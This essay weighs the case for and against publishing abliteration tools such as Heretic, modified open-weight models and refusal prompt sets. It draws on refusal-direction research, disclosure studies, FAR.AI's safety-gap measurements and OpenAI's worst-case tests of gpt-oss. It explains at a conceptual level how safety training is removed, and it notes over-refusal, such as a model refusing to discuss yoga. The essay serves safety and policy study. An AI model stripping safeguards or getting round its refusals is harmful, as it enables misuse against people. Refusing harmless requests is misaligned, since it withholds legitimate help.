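# Publishing tools that remove AI safety behaviour, and the prompt sets that test it: the arguments for and against

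## What is published, and why it is disputed

A large language model produces text by passing its input through billions of numbers, called weights, which a developer sets during training. Some developers keep the weights on their own computers and sell access to the model. Others release open-weight models, such as Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen, whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. Before release, developers usually put a model through safety training, which teaches it to decline harmful requests. People who download the weights can undo this training in their own copy. Software that automates this process is public, and so are many of the requests that researchers use to test whether models refuse. Researchers, companies and legislators disagree about whether anyone should publish the software or the test requests.

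### Refusal, and who controls it

In WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), an NPR report, Huo Jingnan describes how safety training uses large numbers of workers to teach models when to refuse, and still leaves errors. Models comply with some harmful requests, and users complain of over-refusal, where a model refuses a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one.

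Anyone who has a model's weights can remove its refusals, because the tendency to refuse is stored in the same weights as everything else the model has learned, and changing them can weaken it while leaving most other abilities intact. Makers of these modified models often market them as "uncensored". Abliteration is a way to make the change by editing the weights directly, without retraining.

A question to a closed model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, goes to the developer's computers, where the developer can filter and record it, bar the user, and update or withdraw the model. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes this arrangement as defence-in-depth, in which filters and monitoring back up training in case it fails. With an open-weight model, those later layers exist only if the person running the model installs them. Open-weight models therefore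 depend more on refusal training, which users can remove.

Closed models can still be bypassed. Bengio and colleagues report tests in which sophisticated attackers, given ten attempts, got past safeguards about half the time. But a closed model's developer who learns of a bypass can quickly change the model for everyone, while the developer of an open-weight model can only release a better one and hope that people switch.

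But openness has benefits too, and Bengio and colleagues list research access, transparency and reproducibility among them. They also put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones, a gap that has been shrinking, so altered models will be able to do more next year than they can today.

### Five things a person can publish

At least five different things can become public, though public debate tends to treat them as a single act of "removing the guardrails". They differ in who can use them, how much skill they require and whether the publisher can withdraw them.

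A research finding is a claim about how models work, together with the evidence for it. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) studied 13 chat models of up to 72 billion parameters and found that a single direction in each model's internal activity governed refusal. When the researchers suppressed this direction, the models answered harmful requests. When they added it, the models refused harmless ones, and one declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga might be dangerous. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), however, compares 11 categories of refusal and finds distinct directions for them. Findings of this kind are useful to developers who want sturdier safeguards and to specialists who can turn them into working software. Nobody can recall a published finding, because readers still know what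 a paper said after a journal retracts it.

Arditi and colleagues released their research code so that others could repeat their experiment. Users must be able to run the code, understand it and usually adapt it, since experimental code seldom supports anything beyond the experiment. The team estimated that altering a 70-billion-parameter model cost less than five dollars in computing, so by mid-2024 the obstacle was know-how rather than money. Deleting the repository would not remove copies that other people have made.

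An automated tool, or modification framework, lets people with little expertise remove a model's safety behaviour. The best-known is Heretic, written by the German mathematician and software developer Philipp Emanuel Weidmann. It automatically searches for a suitable alteration and tries to disturb the model's other abilities as little as possible. Before Heretic, the work required a working knowledge of models' internal structure, according to *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a survey of public model and code repositories by the AI security company 10a Labs. WYSU reports that it now takes two lines of instructions and, in some cases, a few minutes. Unlike the other four items, a tool can also work on models created after it was written. 10a Labs found one account that had used Heretic on 72 model families in 79 days. A hosting site can take the tool down, but anyone who kept the code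 can post it again.

A modified model takes even less effort to use, because it has already been altered and the user only needs to run it. Other people often compress such models to fit an ordinary computer, and some build them into chatbots on messaging services, so users may never have to download anything. Once copies have spread this way, recalling the model is almost impossible. 10a Labs counted an average of 2.4 repackaged copies for each original, spread over separate accounts and sites. However, a modified model does not improve over time, so one altered in 2024 still has the abilities of a 2024 model.

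The last item, a refusal-evaluation prompt set, is a list of requests, harmful or harmless, that lets a tester see when a model refuses. It contains no model or software. Anyone can read it, but measuring anything with it requires a model to test and a reliable way of grading the answers. Arditi and colleagues used 100 harmful requests from a public set, JailbreakBench, and graded the replies twice, once for stock phrases of refusal and once for harmful content, because a reply without those phrases may still be useless. They also used public harmful requests to locate the refusal direction. Prompt sets are part of the dispute, even though they contain no answers, because the same list can be used both to measure refusal and to help remove it. A publisher can replace a set with a new one but cannot withdraw the old one from people who have it.

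### Favouring one and opposing another

Arditi and colleagues defended publishing their 2024 paper on the ground that people already knew other ways to undo safety training, so their method "marginally lowers the bar" and does not substantially change the risk of releasing open weights. This is an argument about marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what existing tools and information already allow. It was reasonable for a technical paper with experimental code, but it does not automatically apply to Heretic, a program whose whole purpose is to spare users from having to understand the paper. A defender of Heretic needs either a new estimate of the risk the program adds or a different argument.

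Other combinations of views are equally consistent. A security researcher might accept the circulation of a small, weak modified model, believing it can do little harm, but oppose publishing the tool because it will work on stronger models later. A civil libertarian might defend the tool, on the view that general-purpose software deserves the same protection as any other software, but oppose publishing a finished model advertised for fraud. Someone else might publish every harmless request in a prompt set, because these expose over-refusal, but keep the requests about biological weapons for gated release, which is limited to people who identify themselves, accept terms or pass a check. Whether to publish has to be decided separately for each of the five items, and much of the heated disagreement arises because people give an answer about one item and others take it to cover all five.

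### From 2023 to 2026

In 2023, hobbyists were already sharing models made by further training a released model on examples without refusals. Academic researchers reported the same year that a modest amount of such training could undo safety training. When Arditi and colleagues published in June 2024, they described this as well known. Their paper explained why safety behaviour was so easy to remove and showed a simpler way to remove it.

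Heretic was released in November 2025, and the number of new modified models rose steeply afterwards. Within a year it was the most widely used tool of its type, according to *Heretic-Entwickler Philipp Emanuel Weidmann ist tot*, HeadTopics' summary of a report by the German technology outlet heise. Weidmann, Heretic's developer, died in November 2026.

Politicians and the general press took up the issue later, in the spring of 2026. In late April members of the US House of Representatives watched a demonstration of abliterated models by NCITE, a counterterrorism research consortium that the Department of Homeland Security supports. Andy Ogles, a Republican from Tennessee, said afterwards that he was frightened by how readily available the material was on "kind of the black market". WYSU points out that the models and tools are on Hugging Face and GitHub, ordinary public sites for sharing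 models and code. The trade is therefore less sinister than Ogles supposed, but also far easier to find.

In May the Financial Times and Alice, a company that tests AI models for their developers, reported stripping the safeguards from a Meta model in under ten minutes. Futurism's *New Tools Strip AI Guardrails In Minutes* reports the test and Google's reply that abliteration is "a known technical challenge facing all open models" and that its open models go through rigorous safety evaluations before launch. Meta declined to comment. The test showed that altered models will answer, but press demonstrations rarely examine whether the answers are correct or tell the reader anything a search engine would not. Heretic also drew a legal notice.

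### The two positions

One argument for publishing is that the safeguard is weak. Refusal in an open-weight model stops only people who are not trying very hard, and public findings and tools reveal this to governments and companies that rely on it and overestimate their protection. They also let outsiders test what a model would do in bad hands, and give anyone building a stronger safeguard something to test it against. Some people also have legitimate uses for models that don't refuse. Noam Schwartz, Alice's chief executive, mentions cybersecurity research, and Samuel Hunter of NCITE says police may want to simulate a terrorist attack. Weidmann added a political argument. He regarded a language model as a tool for finding and processing information, much like a search engine, and objected that very few companies decide what it may output. If only the powerful had unrestricted models, he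 told NPR, that would "lock in power structures forever".

Opponents reply that effort is itself a safeguard. Most people who might misuse a model are neither skilled nor patient, so a task that took a specialist an afternoon still hindered them. Kawin Ethayarajh of the University of Chicago told the Financial Times that removal once took an informed and persistent actor but is now much easier for the average person. Automation lowers the obstacle for everyone at once, including for models not yet released, and no one can restore it. Researchers who need an altered model can make one, or obtain one through gated release, without handing it to the public. Hunter also worries about the cheerful enthusiasm with which some abliterated models respond to violent plans, apart from any information they provide, and fears what it does to a person with no other company.

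Supporters and critics of publication agree that a model's refusals can be removed and that publication is hard to reverse. They disagree about whether the effort that published tools save was deterring anyone likely to cause serious harm, and about whether research needs public tools or could manage with restricted access.

### What could settle it

Theory can explain when disclosure helps defenders more than attackers, but determining whether those conditions hold here requires evidence of what has happened. If published tools have led to safeguards with better tamper resistance, meaning safety behaviour that survives deliberate alteration of the weights, that considerably strengthens the case for publishing. It strengthens the case less if the same researchers would have developed those safeguards using private copies.

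Experiments can measure what an altered model gives its user. Most studies report the compliance rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model answers, which is easy to obtain but also easy to misread. In tests by Arditi and colleagues, one modified Llama-2 model complied with 22.6 or 79.9 percent of requests, depending only on the test setup. Even when the rate is stable, it doesn't measure uplift, which is how much the model improves a person's ability to do something compared with the other means they have. A study that gave some novices a modified model and others only a search engine would address the dispute far more directly than another demonstration that the refusals are gone.

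Counts of what circulates can test the claim that skill was a barrier, because if it was, output should change when a tool appears. But 10a Labs sorted its repositories with a single language model and did not check the results against human judgement. Counting public repositories also does not show who runs their contents or why.

Reports of use are the most direct evidence of harm, but they are the hardest to gather because a modified model can run on a private computer with no internet connection, where its original developer cannot observe it. A shortage of confirmed cases is therefore weak evidence of safety, though it has some value because serious attacks tend to bring investigators, who examine computers. Past attempts at restriction bear on the practical question of whether restriction works. If removing a tool or a model from the large hosting sites hardly changes how easily people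 can get it, even someone convinced of the harm has reason to put their effort elsewhere.

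## The theoretical case for and against publication

People argued about publishing dangerous AI research before chatbots had refusals to remove. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote plausible English, but held back the largest version, fearing that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Other researchers objected. A team at the University of Washington built a model called Grover specifically to write disinformation and published the code, arguing that defenders needed to study the threat. Two master's students at Brown University rebuilt GPT-2 and released their copy to show that withholding it was futile. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, noticed that people in this debate had borrowed their terms, and often their conclusions, from computer security, where researchers routinely publish flaws in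 software. They tried to work out when publishing makes people safer.

### When publishing helps attackers more

A publication can help both attackers, who want to use it to cause harm, and defenders, who want to prevent that harm. Shevlane and Dafoe ask which group gains more. They consider only deliberate misuse and leave out the ordinary benefits of open science, so even if attackers clearly gain more, that would not settle whether to publish.

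How much attackers gain from publication depends partly on whether they would have obtained the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or hearing it from one another. Shevlane and Dafoe warn against considering only the most capable attackers when judging this. A state can hire researchers who would work out within days how to remove a model's refusals, but most people who might misuse a model lack a state's resources.

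How much a publication helps attackers also depends on whether they can use what they read. Some publications contain everything an attacker needs, while others require further skill, money or equipment. Publication therefore gives the most help to people who are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but could not have found it themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of ability the "Goldilocks zone", and it varies with the form of the publication. A scientific insight mainly helps people who were close to having it. Code helps people with less skill, and an easy tool helps those with almost no expertise. The program Heretic and the finding that a single direction governs refusal therefore help largely different people, even though both concern the same weakness.

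Publishing only an insight does not prevent a tool from following, because other people often build it. The tool Heretic, for example, followed Arditi and colleagues' paper by seventeen months. Shevlane and Dafoe therefore recommend judging a whole line of research by what it is likely to become, rather than each paper by its present limitations.

Defenders also gain from a publication only what they did not already have, such as a technical idea or a warning about a danger they had not noticed. Specialists already knew that users could undo safety training, so they learned little about that from Heretic. Legislators were slower to notice, but they were alerted by a demonstration, and a demonstration does not require giving the public a tool.

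Defenders who learn of a weakness still need a way to fix it. Shevlane and Dafoe ask how many people will work on a fix, whether the weakness is superficial or built into the system, whether defenders can detect an attack, and how easily a fix would spread. In 2003 a researcher showed how to derive the master key to a building from one of its ordinary keys. The only complete fix was to replace the locks by hand, building by building, and locksmiths called him irresponsible. Designs for uranium centrifuges are a more extreme case, because they help a country build a bomb but don't help its neighbour build a shelter.

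Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research does more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They reason from general features of the field and offer no measurements. Much of their argument depends on the observation that AI misuse often exploits social habits that change slowly, such as trusting a familiar voice on the telephone. This applies well to modified models that help with fraud, but less well to those that help with weapons, where an attacker still has to acquire materials and carry out physical work.

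### What happened when researchers disclosed software flaws

People in computer security have argued for decades about how to disclose flaws. Stewart and Cross (2013) describe one camp that supports full disclosure, which means telling everyone about a flaw immediately so that users can protect themselves and the software's maker has to act. The other camp supports coordinated disclosure, telling the maker privately and waiting for a fix, because attackers also read announcements. *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea* reports no good empirical data for the popular claim that public embarrassment improves software.

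The evidence about attacks is better. *The Impact of Immediate Disclosure on Attack Diffusion and Volume* (Ransbotham and Mitra, 2013) analysed security alerts from 960 clients of an American security company. When researchers disclosed a flaw immediately, attacks spread sooner and reached slightly more of the potential targets, but the total volume of attacks fell slightly. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (Mitra and Ransbotham, 2015) compared fully disclosed flaws with those disclosed to a limited group. Full disclosure again led to earlier and more widespread attacks, but total volume did not change. The effect was larger when researchers were reporting many flaws, perhaps because attackers choose moments when defenders are busy.

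The two researchers explained the later results in an article for LSE Business Review. In their log of 2.4 billion alerts, attacks on fully disclosed flaws both began and ended sooner. Attackers abandon a method when it stops working, so the early end suggests that full disclosure led defenders to install countermeasures faster. The researchers concluded that full disclosure does measurable harm as well as good, but not that limited disclosure is better. One weakness of the comparison is that the people who found the flaws also chose how to disclose them, so the flaws in each group may have differed in other ways.

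In a third arrangement, intermediaries pay researchers for reports of flaws and handle the information privately. Ransbotham, Mitra and Ramsey examined two years of alerts in *Are Markets for Vulnerabilities Effective?* and found that this arrangement did better on every measure: it slowed the spread of attacks, lowered the risk of attack and reduced the number of attempts.

Even in the field that publishes most freely, telling everyone at once led to earlier attacks, but defenders made up for this by fixing their systems sooner.

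### A model that nobody can patch

A software flaw usually endangers the person who has to install the fix, so that person has every reason to install it. But the person who would have to install a fix on a modified model is the one who removed its refusals. Even a perfect repair for last year's model would not stop anyone who wanted the unrepaired version, because they already have a copy and can keep it.

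*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), published by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese model developer Z.AI, makes the related point that a correction to an ordinary defect works only if the people building on the model adopt it. The early end to attacks that Ransbotham and Mitra found therefore has no equivalent here. A method of removing refusals from a particular model keeps working on that model for as long as copies exist.

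Disclosure can still protect later releases. If a published attack leads a developer to build a new model that withstands it, the benefit could be large, since later models will usually be more capable. But somebody has to invent the stronger safeguard, and developers then have to use it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that private companies currently have limited incentives to research and develop such safeguards. Until developers use them, an automated tool works on each new model as it appears. Whether publication helps therefore depends on whether safeguards improve faster than the tool's users can adapt, which is a question for empirical research rather than theory.

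Defenders can also use defences that don't require changing the model. A spam filter, for example, can stop a fraudulent email whether a person, a closed model or a modified model wrote it. Preparing such defences requires knowing what altered models can do, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends assessing open-weight models under malicious alteration for this reason. This is a good argument for letting evaluators modify models, but a weaker one for giving everyone a tool to do so, because evaluators can work without a tool or share one among themselves.

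Because publication is permanent, an author also has some reason to wait. A tool withheld this year can still be published next year, so if better evidence about harm is expected, the author can wait for it before deciding. This argument is weaker if other people are about to release something equivalent, and waiting also means losing research and outside scrutiny. The argument no longer applies to Heretic, which is already public, but it does apply to future tools.

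### Marginal risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, approach the problem through marginal risk. They were considering whether to release models' weights, but their method suits tools too. It has six steps:

1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Describe the risk that exists already.
3. Describe the defences that exist already.
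4. Show what the release adds to the risk.
5. Judge how easily defenders could respond to the addition.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to seven studies of misuse, on subjects from phishing to biological weapons, and found the analysis incomplete in six, though they did not call the studies wrong. For example, if a study shows that a model gives accurate information about dangerous pathogens but doesn't cover whether the same information is on the internet, it cannot by itself show that the model adds risk.

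They then worked through two cases themselves. They judged the marginal risk of open models low for software that finds security flaws automatically, because attackers already had automated tools and defenders could use the new ones at least as well. But they thought the marginal risk was considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent. Photoshop had long made such images possible, but open image models let people with no skill produce them on an ordinary laptop or even a phone, and victims had already suffered as a result.

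Kapoor and colleagues' conclusion about security is now dated. They assumed that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders. By May 2026, WYSU was reporting that the most advanced closed models were becoming good at writing code to exploit flaws as well as finding them, and open-weight models are not far behind. More generally, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* still lists the added risk of open-weight models, compared with closed ones, as unclear.

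Whether to publish a modification framework depends heavily on what people could get without it. In an invented example, 1,000 people want a modified version of some model. Fifty have the skill to make one, and 900, including those fifty, could obtain one ready-made. After someone publishes a tool, the number who could make one rises from 50 to 600, but the number who could get one by some means rises only from 900 to 920.

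| Invented figures, out of 1,000 people | Without the tool | With the tool | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could make a modified version | 50 | 600 | 550 |
| Could get one, if modified versions already circulate | 900 | 920 | 20 |
| Could get one, if the model is new and nobody has shared a modified version | 50 | 600 | 550 |

The tool gave 550 more people the ability to alter a model, as a critic may correctly say, but only 20 of them gained access to an altered model, because the rest could already download one. When a model is new and no altered version is in circulation, people have to make their own, so the tool gives all 550 access.

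The difference in access does not last, because sooner or later somebody shares a modified version, but a tool also makes that happen sooner. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the first shared version appears 30 days after a model's release without the tool and 2 days after it with the tool. Over the first 30 days, 50 people have access without the tool, which is 1,500 person-days. With the tool, 600 people have access for 2 days and 920 for the other 28, which is 26,960 person-days, about eighteen times as much. Over a full year, the tool adds only about 11 percent. If the real proportions were similar, a tool would matter mostly in the first weeks after each release, and it would matter again whenever a developer released a more capable model.

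The example measures access rather than harm. It leaves out how many of the 1,000 mean to hurt anyone, whether the model would help them do it, and whether the 20 latecomers are more or less dangerous than the rest. Kapoor and colleagues also acknowledge that their method covers only threats somebody has thought of and provides no way to weigh added risk against added benefit.

### "It is already available"

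Arditi and colleagues defended their paper by saying that other ways to undo safety training already existed. Shevlane and Dafoe would reject that defence. They allow an author to take into account what attackers would discover for themselves, but not what other researchers have published or soon will. They want researchers to ask what decision they would want the whole field to adopt, rather than what difference one publication makes.

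The invented figures show how much depends on this disagreement. Suppose that nobody has yet published either a tool or a modified version, so only 50 people have access. If modified versions come first, they add 850 people and the later tool adds 20. If the tool comes first, it adds 550 and the modified versions add 320. Access reaches 920 people either way, but the tool looks almost harmless if it comes second and serious if it comes first. Whoever publishes second can truthfully say that most of the damage was already done, and when there are many publishers, nearly all of them publish after someone else.

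The same difficulty arises when companies assess their models. Bengio and colleagues warned in January 2025 that many small increases in risk can add up to an unacceptable one, and advised setting a tolerable level of total risk before measuring each increase. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates comparisons with a world before modern AI from comparisons with the riskiest models already available. Each new model can look safe under the second kind of comparison while total risk keeps growing. A forum post titled *marginal risk is bs* adds that anyone can pass a test of marginal risk by making each increase smaller.

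People may not be using a model or tool even if it is available. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, studied companies that reserve the right to weaken their safeguards if a competitor has weaker ones. They list conditions under which this would not make misuse worse: bad actors know about the riskier model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both models together. They doubt that these conditions usually hold. The same doubts apply to modified models. An obscure file on a hosting site is available in principle, but a famous tool that runs in two lines of code makes people aware that safety behaviour can be removed and saves them the search for a way to do it.

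Williams and colleagues also point out that a company could use a powerful modified model as part of the baseline that justifies weaker safeguards of its own. In October 2025 at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks referred, openly or by implication, to risk relative to competitors' models, and Microsoft's framework mentioned open-weight models already available. Williams and colleagues do not report that any company has used a modified model this way, but tool developers who count only a modified model's direct users would overlook the risk.

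A tool's author can fairly reply that if modified versions of an old model are on thousands of computers, refusing to publish another way to make them protects almost nobody. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, similarly observes in its *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) that a fixed historical standard could handicap careful developers if others go ahead with weaker safeguards.

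The right comparison depends on who is deciding and about what. An individual author deciding whether to alter an old, widely copied model can reasonably take what is already available as given. A conference, hosting site or legislature sets a rule for many authors at once, so it has to consider their combined effect, and for that purpose Shevlane and Dafoe's argument is stronger. The "it is already available" argument also doesn't apply to a newly released model, where a tool adds the most.

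### User control and concentrated power

Some people would defend publication even if it carried a measurable risk. Their first argument is that users should control their own software. Someone who downloads a model runs it on their own machine and at their own expense, and may reasonably object when it refuses a request. Weidmann told NPR that criminal use is "a corollary of what AI models are: namely, tools". Refusals also affect people with legitimate purposes. Kapoor and colleagues mention researchers who simulate human behaviour, including toxic speech, and who used models without safety filters because filters would have suppressed what they were studying.

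A critic can accept all of that and still oppose publishing the tool, because a user's right to alter their own copy does not obviously include a right to equip everyone else to alter theirs. Weidmann's side has a good answer: a freedom only experts can exercise is not worth much to other people. I think this answer works better for some refusals than for others, but the argument for user freedom requires that the user alone choose which ones to remove.

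If a model refuses to discuss yoga, a developer could meet the user's need by reducing over-refusal while leaving the other refusals in place. Weidmann's supporters can respond that someone would still have to decide which refusals are mistakes, and that the user should make that decision.

Weidmann objects that a few companies decide what is acceptable, which he told NPR creates a stifling intellectual climate. Kapoor and colleagues argue more mildly that closed developers decide alone how their models may behave, much as social media platforms decide what people may post, whereas open weights let other people set different limits. Weidmann's objection only partly supports Heretic, because he was talking about the large companies that make closed models, which Heretic cannot alter. Open-weight developers in several countries already offer alternatives, and anyone with the skill can retrain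 them. Heretic gives people without that skill an alternative that does not refuse, which is a real gain in choice but a smaller one than breaking the companies' control would be.

Weidmann's remaining argument was that the powerful should not be the only ones with unrestricted models. Shevlane and Dafoe's theory gives this some support, since secrecy hinders the most capable actors least. A government can modify a model itself whether or not anyone publishes a tool, so restricting publication mainly affects everyone else. But a published tool equalises power less than the argument suggests. Tse and colleagues point out that running and retraining the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing power and expertise. A citizen with an unrestricted model on a laptop is better off than with none, and can at least study what such models do, but is still far behind a state running one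 in a data centre.

### Responsibility and consent

Opponents of publication also argue from principle that people share responsibility for misuse they could foresee. Weidmann foresaw that criminals would use unrestricted models, since he described such use as a consequence of the models being tools. Opponents also argue that an author bears some responsibility even if the harm would have happened anyway. Williams and colleagues give the example of a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two would have caused the disease. No single mine's precautions would have saved him, yet courts in some jurisdictions would hold all five liable.

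The best reply is that the mines exposed their own workers directly, while someone who publishes a tool has no dealings with the victim. Another adult has to freely decide to commit a crime with it, and most people place the main blame on that person. Security researchers have long accepted tools that can be misused on this reasoning. They openly use Metasploit, a free program for testing whether attackers could break into a system, even though it is useful to attackers as well as owners. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because an owner can fix a hole found with Metasploit, but nobody can fix the copies of a model that other people have already downloaded.

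Responsibility also comes in degrees, and authors can reduce theirs. Shevlane and Dafoe suggest putting extra effort into defensive tools and publishing those more widely than offensive ones, or circulating sensitive work only among researchers. An author who could easily have done this but did not bother has a weaker defence than one who tried.

The other objection is that people defrauded with the help of a modified model never consented to the risk, while the person running it chose to do so and gets the benefit. Ransbotham and Mitra raise a similar concern about disclosure in general, that poorer and less sophisticated people may bear more of the harm. Such people are also less likely to have filters, advisers or lawyers.

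Defenders of publication can reply that nobody asks the whole public for consent before releasing a camera or an encryption program, and that a society which required it would release very little. Withholding a tool also harms people who had no say, such as independent researchers without the connections to get restricted access. Lack of consent therefore can't rule out publication by itself, but it does give harm to outsiders more weight than risks that users accept for themselves. This matters a great deal when someone makes sexual images of a real person, but hardly at all when a novelist wants a murderer's monologue that a cautious model will not write.

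## What published tools have contributed to safety research

Supporters of publication say open tools let researchers check one another's work and build better safeguards. Enough research on altered models now exists to test this claim.

The claim combines three separate benefits. Reproducing a result requires a precise description of the original experiment. Stress-testing a defence means trying to break a safeguard that someone else built, so the tester needs the safeguard. Informing a release decision means finding out what a model could do if misused, before anyone outside the developer has its weights. A public tool for removing refusals might help with all three, but private code, access for vetted researchers or a clear written method might work just as well.

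### FAR.AI's toolkit

In July 2025 FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, published software that removes a model's refusals and tests the model before and after. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) call the difference in dangerous capability between the two versions the safety gap. They found no public evidence that Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek tested their open-weight models after trying to defeat the safeguards. A developer that tests only the refusing version learns little about what people will do with the weights.

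FAR.AI's announcement, *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap between Safety Trained and Helpful Only*, gives four reasons for the release. The toolkit would demonstrate how easily refusals can be removed, let researchers track the safety gap as models grow, combine removal and measurement in one package, and push developers towards stronger safeguards. For the last reason, FAR.AI cites AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks on image recognition models that gave researchers a common test and spurred work on defences. AutoAttack is a fair precedent for having a shared test, but few people outside research had any use for it, whereas many people want a model that doesn't refuse.

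Measuring the gap directly would take a set of realistic hazardous questions with expert answers. The team knew of no such set, and publishing one would be dangerous, so they multiplied two easier measurements. The first was accuracy on WMDP, a public multiple-choice test whose questions are harmless in themselves but cover knowledge related to weapons. The second was the compliance rate on openly hazardous questions that the team generated, 312 of them about chemistry. A model that gets 60 percent of the multiple-choice questions right and complies with half the hazardous requests scores 0.30.

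The table shows the chemistry results for Llama 3 models, with scores calculated by multiplying the paper's rounded figures. The altered versions are the ones the team retrained, because retraining was the only method it managed to apply at every model size.

| Model size (parameters) | Accuracy, original / altered | Compliance, original / altered | Score, original / altered | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
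| 1 billion | 40% / 40% | 3% / 55% | 0.01 / 0.22 | 0.21 |
| 3 billion | 46% / 46% | 5% / 63% | 0.02 / 0.29 | 0.27 |
| 8 billion | 53% / 55% | 2% / 75% | 0.01 / 0.41 | 0.40 |
| 70 billion | 65% / 65% | 21% / 82% | 0.14 / 0.53 | 0.40 |
| 405 billion | 73% / 74% | 6% / 86% | 0.04 / 0.64 | 0.59 |

Alteration made the models more willing to answer but barely changed what they knew. Larger models know more, so an altered large model scores higher than an altered small one. The gap between original and altered scores nearly triples from the smallest model to the largest. It does not grow between 8 and 70 billion parameters, however, because the 70-billion model already complied with a fifth of the requests before alteration. An earlier 70-billion version already complied with 41 percent, so its gap was only 0.24, although its altered form scored almost as high. A small gap can therefore mean that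 the original safeguards were poor, so the altered score is the better measure of danger. FAR.AI's announcement used a different set of chemistry questions and reported the same overall growth with size.

None of these findings required a public tool, because FAR.AI made them before anyone else could use the software. The removal methods came from earlier papers. The toolkit could not alter the 405-billion-parameter model on the team's hardware, so the researchers wrote separate code for it, and that code produced the most striking row in the table.

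Public release lets other people repeat the work with little effort and extend it to new models. Shared code also gives more consistent results than a written description. The team's two removal methods gave compliance rates of 75 and 99 percent on the same 8-billion-parameter model, so two laboratories that each wrote their own software could easily get different results for reasons unrelated to the model. However, they would get the same consistency if FAR.AI sent the code to researchers on request.

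FAR.AI could also have published the tests and restricted the tools for removing refusals. It had already limited its release by publishing its new hazardous questions without answers, and it suggested that other researchers might keep more sensitive questions private. The tests are useful by themselves. Retraining the 8-billion-parameter model on harmless examples, as a business might do to customise it, raised its compliance with hazardous chemistry requests from 2 percent to at least 80 percent. A business would need only the tests to check whether this had happened to its own model.

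### What OpenAI tested before releasing gpt-oss

Before releasing its two open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI altered the larger one to see how dangerous an attacker could make it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the researchers removed the model's refusals and then trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and in cybersecurity. They imagined an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, who could retrain an existing model but not build one as good from scratch.

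They compared the altered gpt-oss with o3, a closed OpenAI model, and with three open-weight models from Chinese developers. OpenAI's rules for dangerous capabilities set a threshold called High, which in biology means giving novices meaningful extra help to create known biological threats. OpenAI had already judged that o3 was below this threshold. On four in-house biology tests, the altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one and did worse on the rest. In further tests with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, it did about as well as o3 on average and three to five points better than a DeepSeek model with web access. In cybersecurity it trailed o3 throughout, and it completed none of the simulated network attacks unless the testers gave it hints.

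Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a little to the biological capability of open-weight models but would not significantly advance it. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and agreed that the altered model did not reach High in either field. The results contributed to the decision to release the models.

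The estimate may be too high or too low. The team did not give the rival open-weight models the same treatment, so those models are probably more dangerous at worst than the comparison suggests, and gpt-oss probably adds less than it appears to. But the team's training data were limited and its supporting software was simple, so a determined attacker might get more out of gpt-oss than OpenAI did. Most of the tests were harmless stand-ins for dangerous work, and none had a novice do laboratory work. The conclusion also applies only to one model in August 2025, when the open-weight models available for comparison were weaker than today's.

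This is the clearest example of research on an altered model informing a release decision, and OpenAI did it with its own training software, not a public tool. The paper does not cite FAR.AI's toolkit, which had come out only the month before. It cites several publicly shared modified models, but only as evidence that people make them. OpenAI published its results and an outline of the method but kept the altered weights private. It judged that the value of being open about the process outweighed the small help an outline would give attackers. SecureBio's part in the work shows that an outside body can help test an altered model without the model being released publicly.

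The drawback of this arrangement is that nobody outside OpenAI can reproduce the result. An outside check would be useful because OpenAI wanted to release the model and also judged whether releasing it was safe. Anyone can now download gpt-oss and alter it, but a researcher who got a lower score would not know whether OpenAI had overestimated the danger or had trained the model better. A public removal tool would do little about this. In cybersecurity, the original gpt-oss never refused the test questions, so removing its refusals changed nothing. Outside researchers lack OpenAI's training data, software and computing budget, which vetted access could provide but a download of Heretic could not.

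### Leaving the knowledge out

FAR.AI's figures suggest that refusals are a weak safeguard because the knowledge stays in the model. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent models from learning it. The team came from EleutherAI (a research group that builds open models), the UK government's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford.

The researchers first searched the training text for terms connected with biological threats. Documents containing at least two such terms went to a small language model trained to tell hazardous material from ordinary biology. More than nine in ten documents passed the first check and skipped the second, so filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing used for training. The researchers then trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on the full text and some on filtered text. For one version,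 they skipped the second check and removed every document the word search had caught, about 8 percent of documents in the main stage of training. The models trained on filtered text did much worse on questions related to biological threats and no worse on unrelated subjects.

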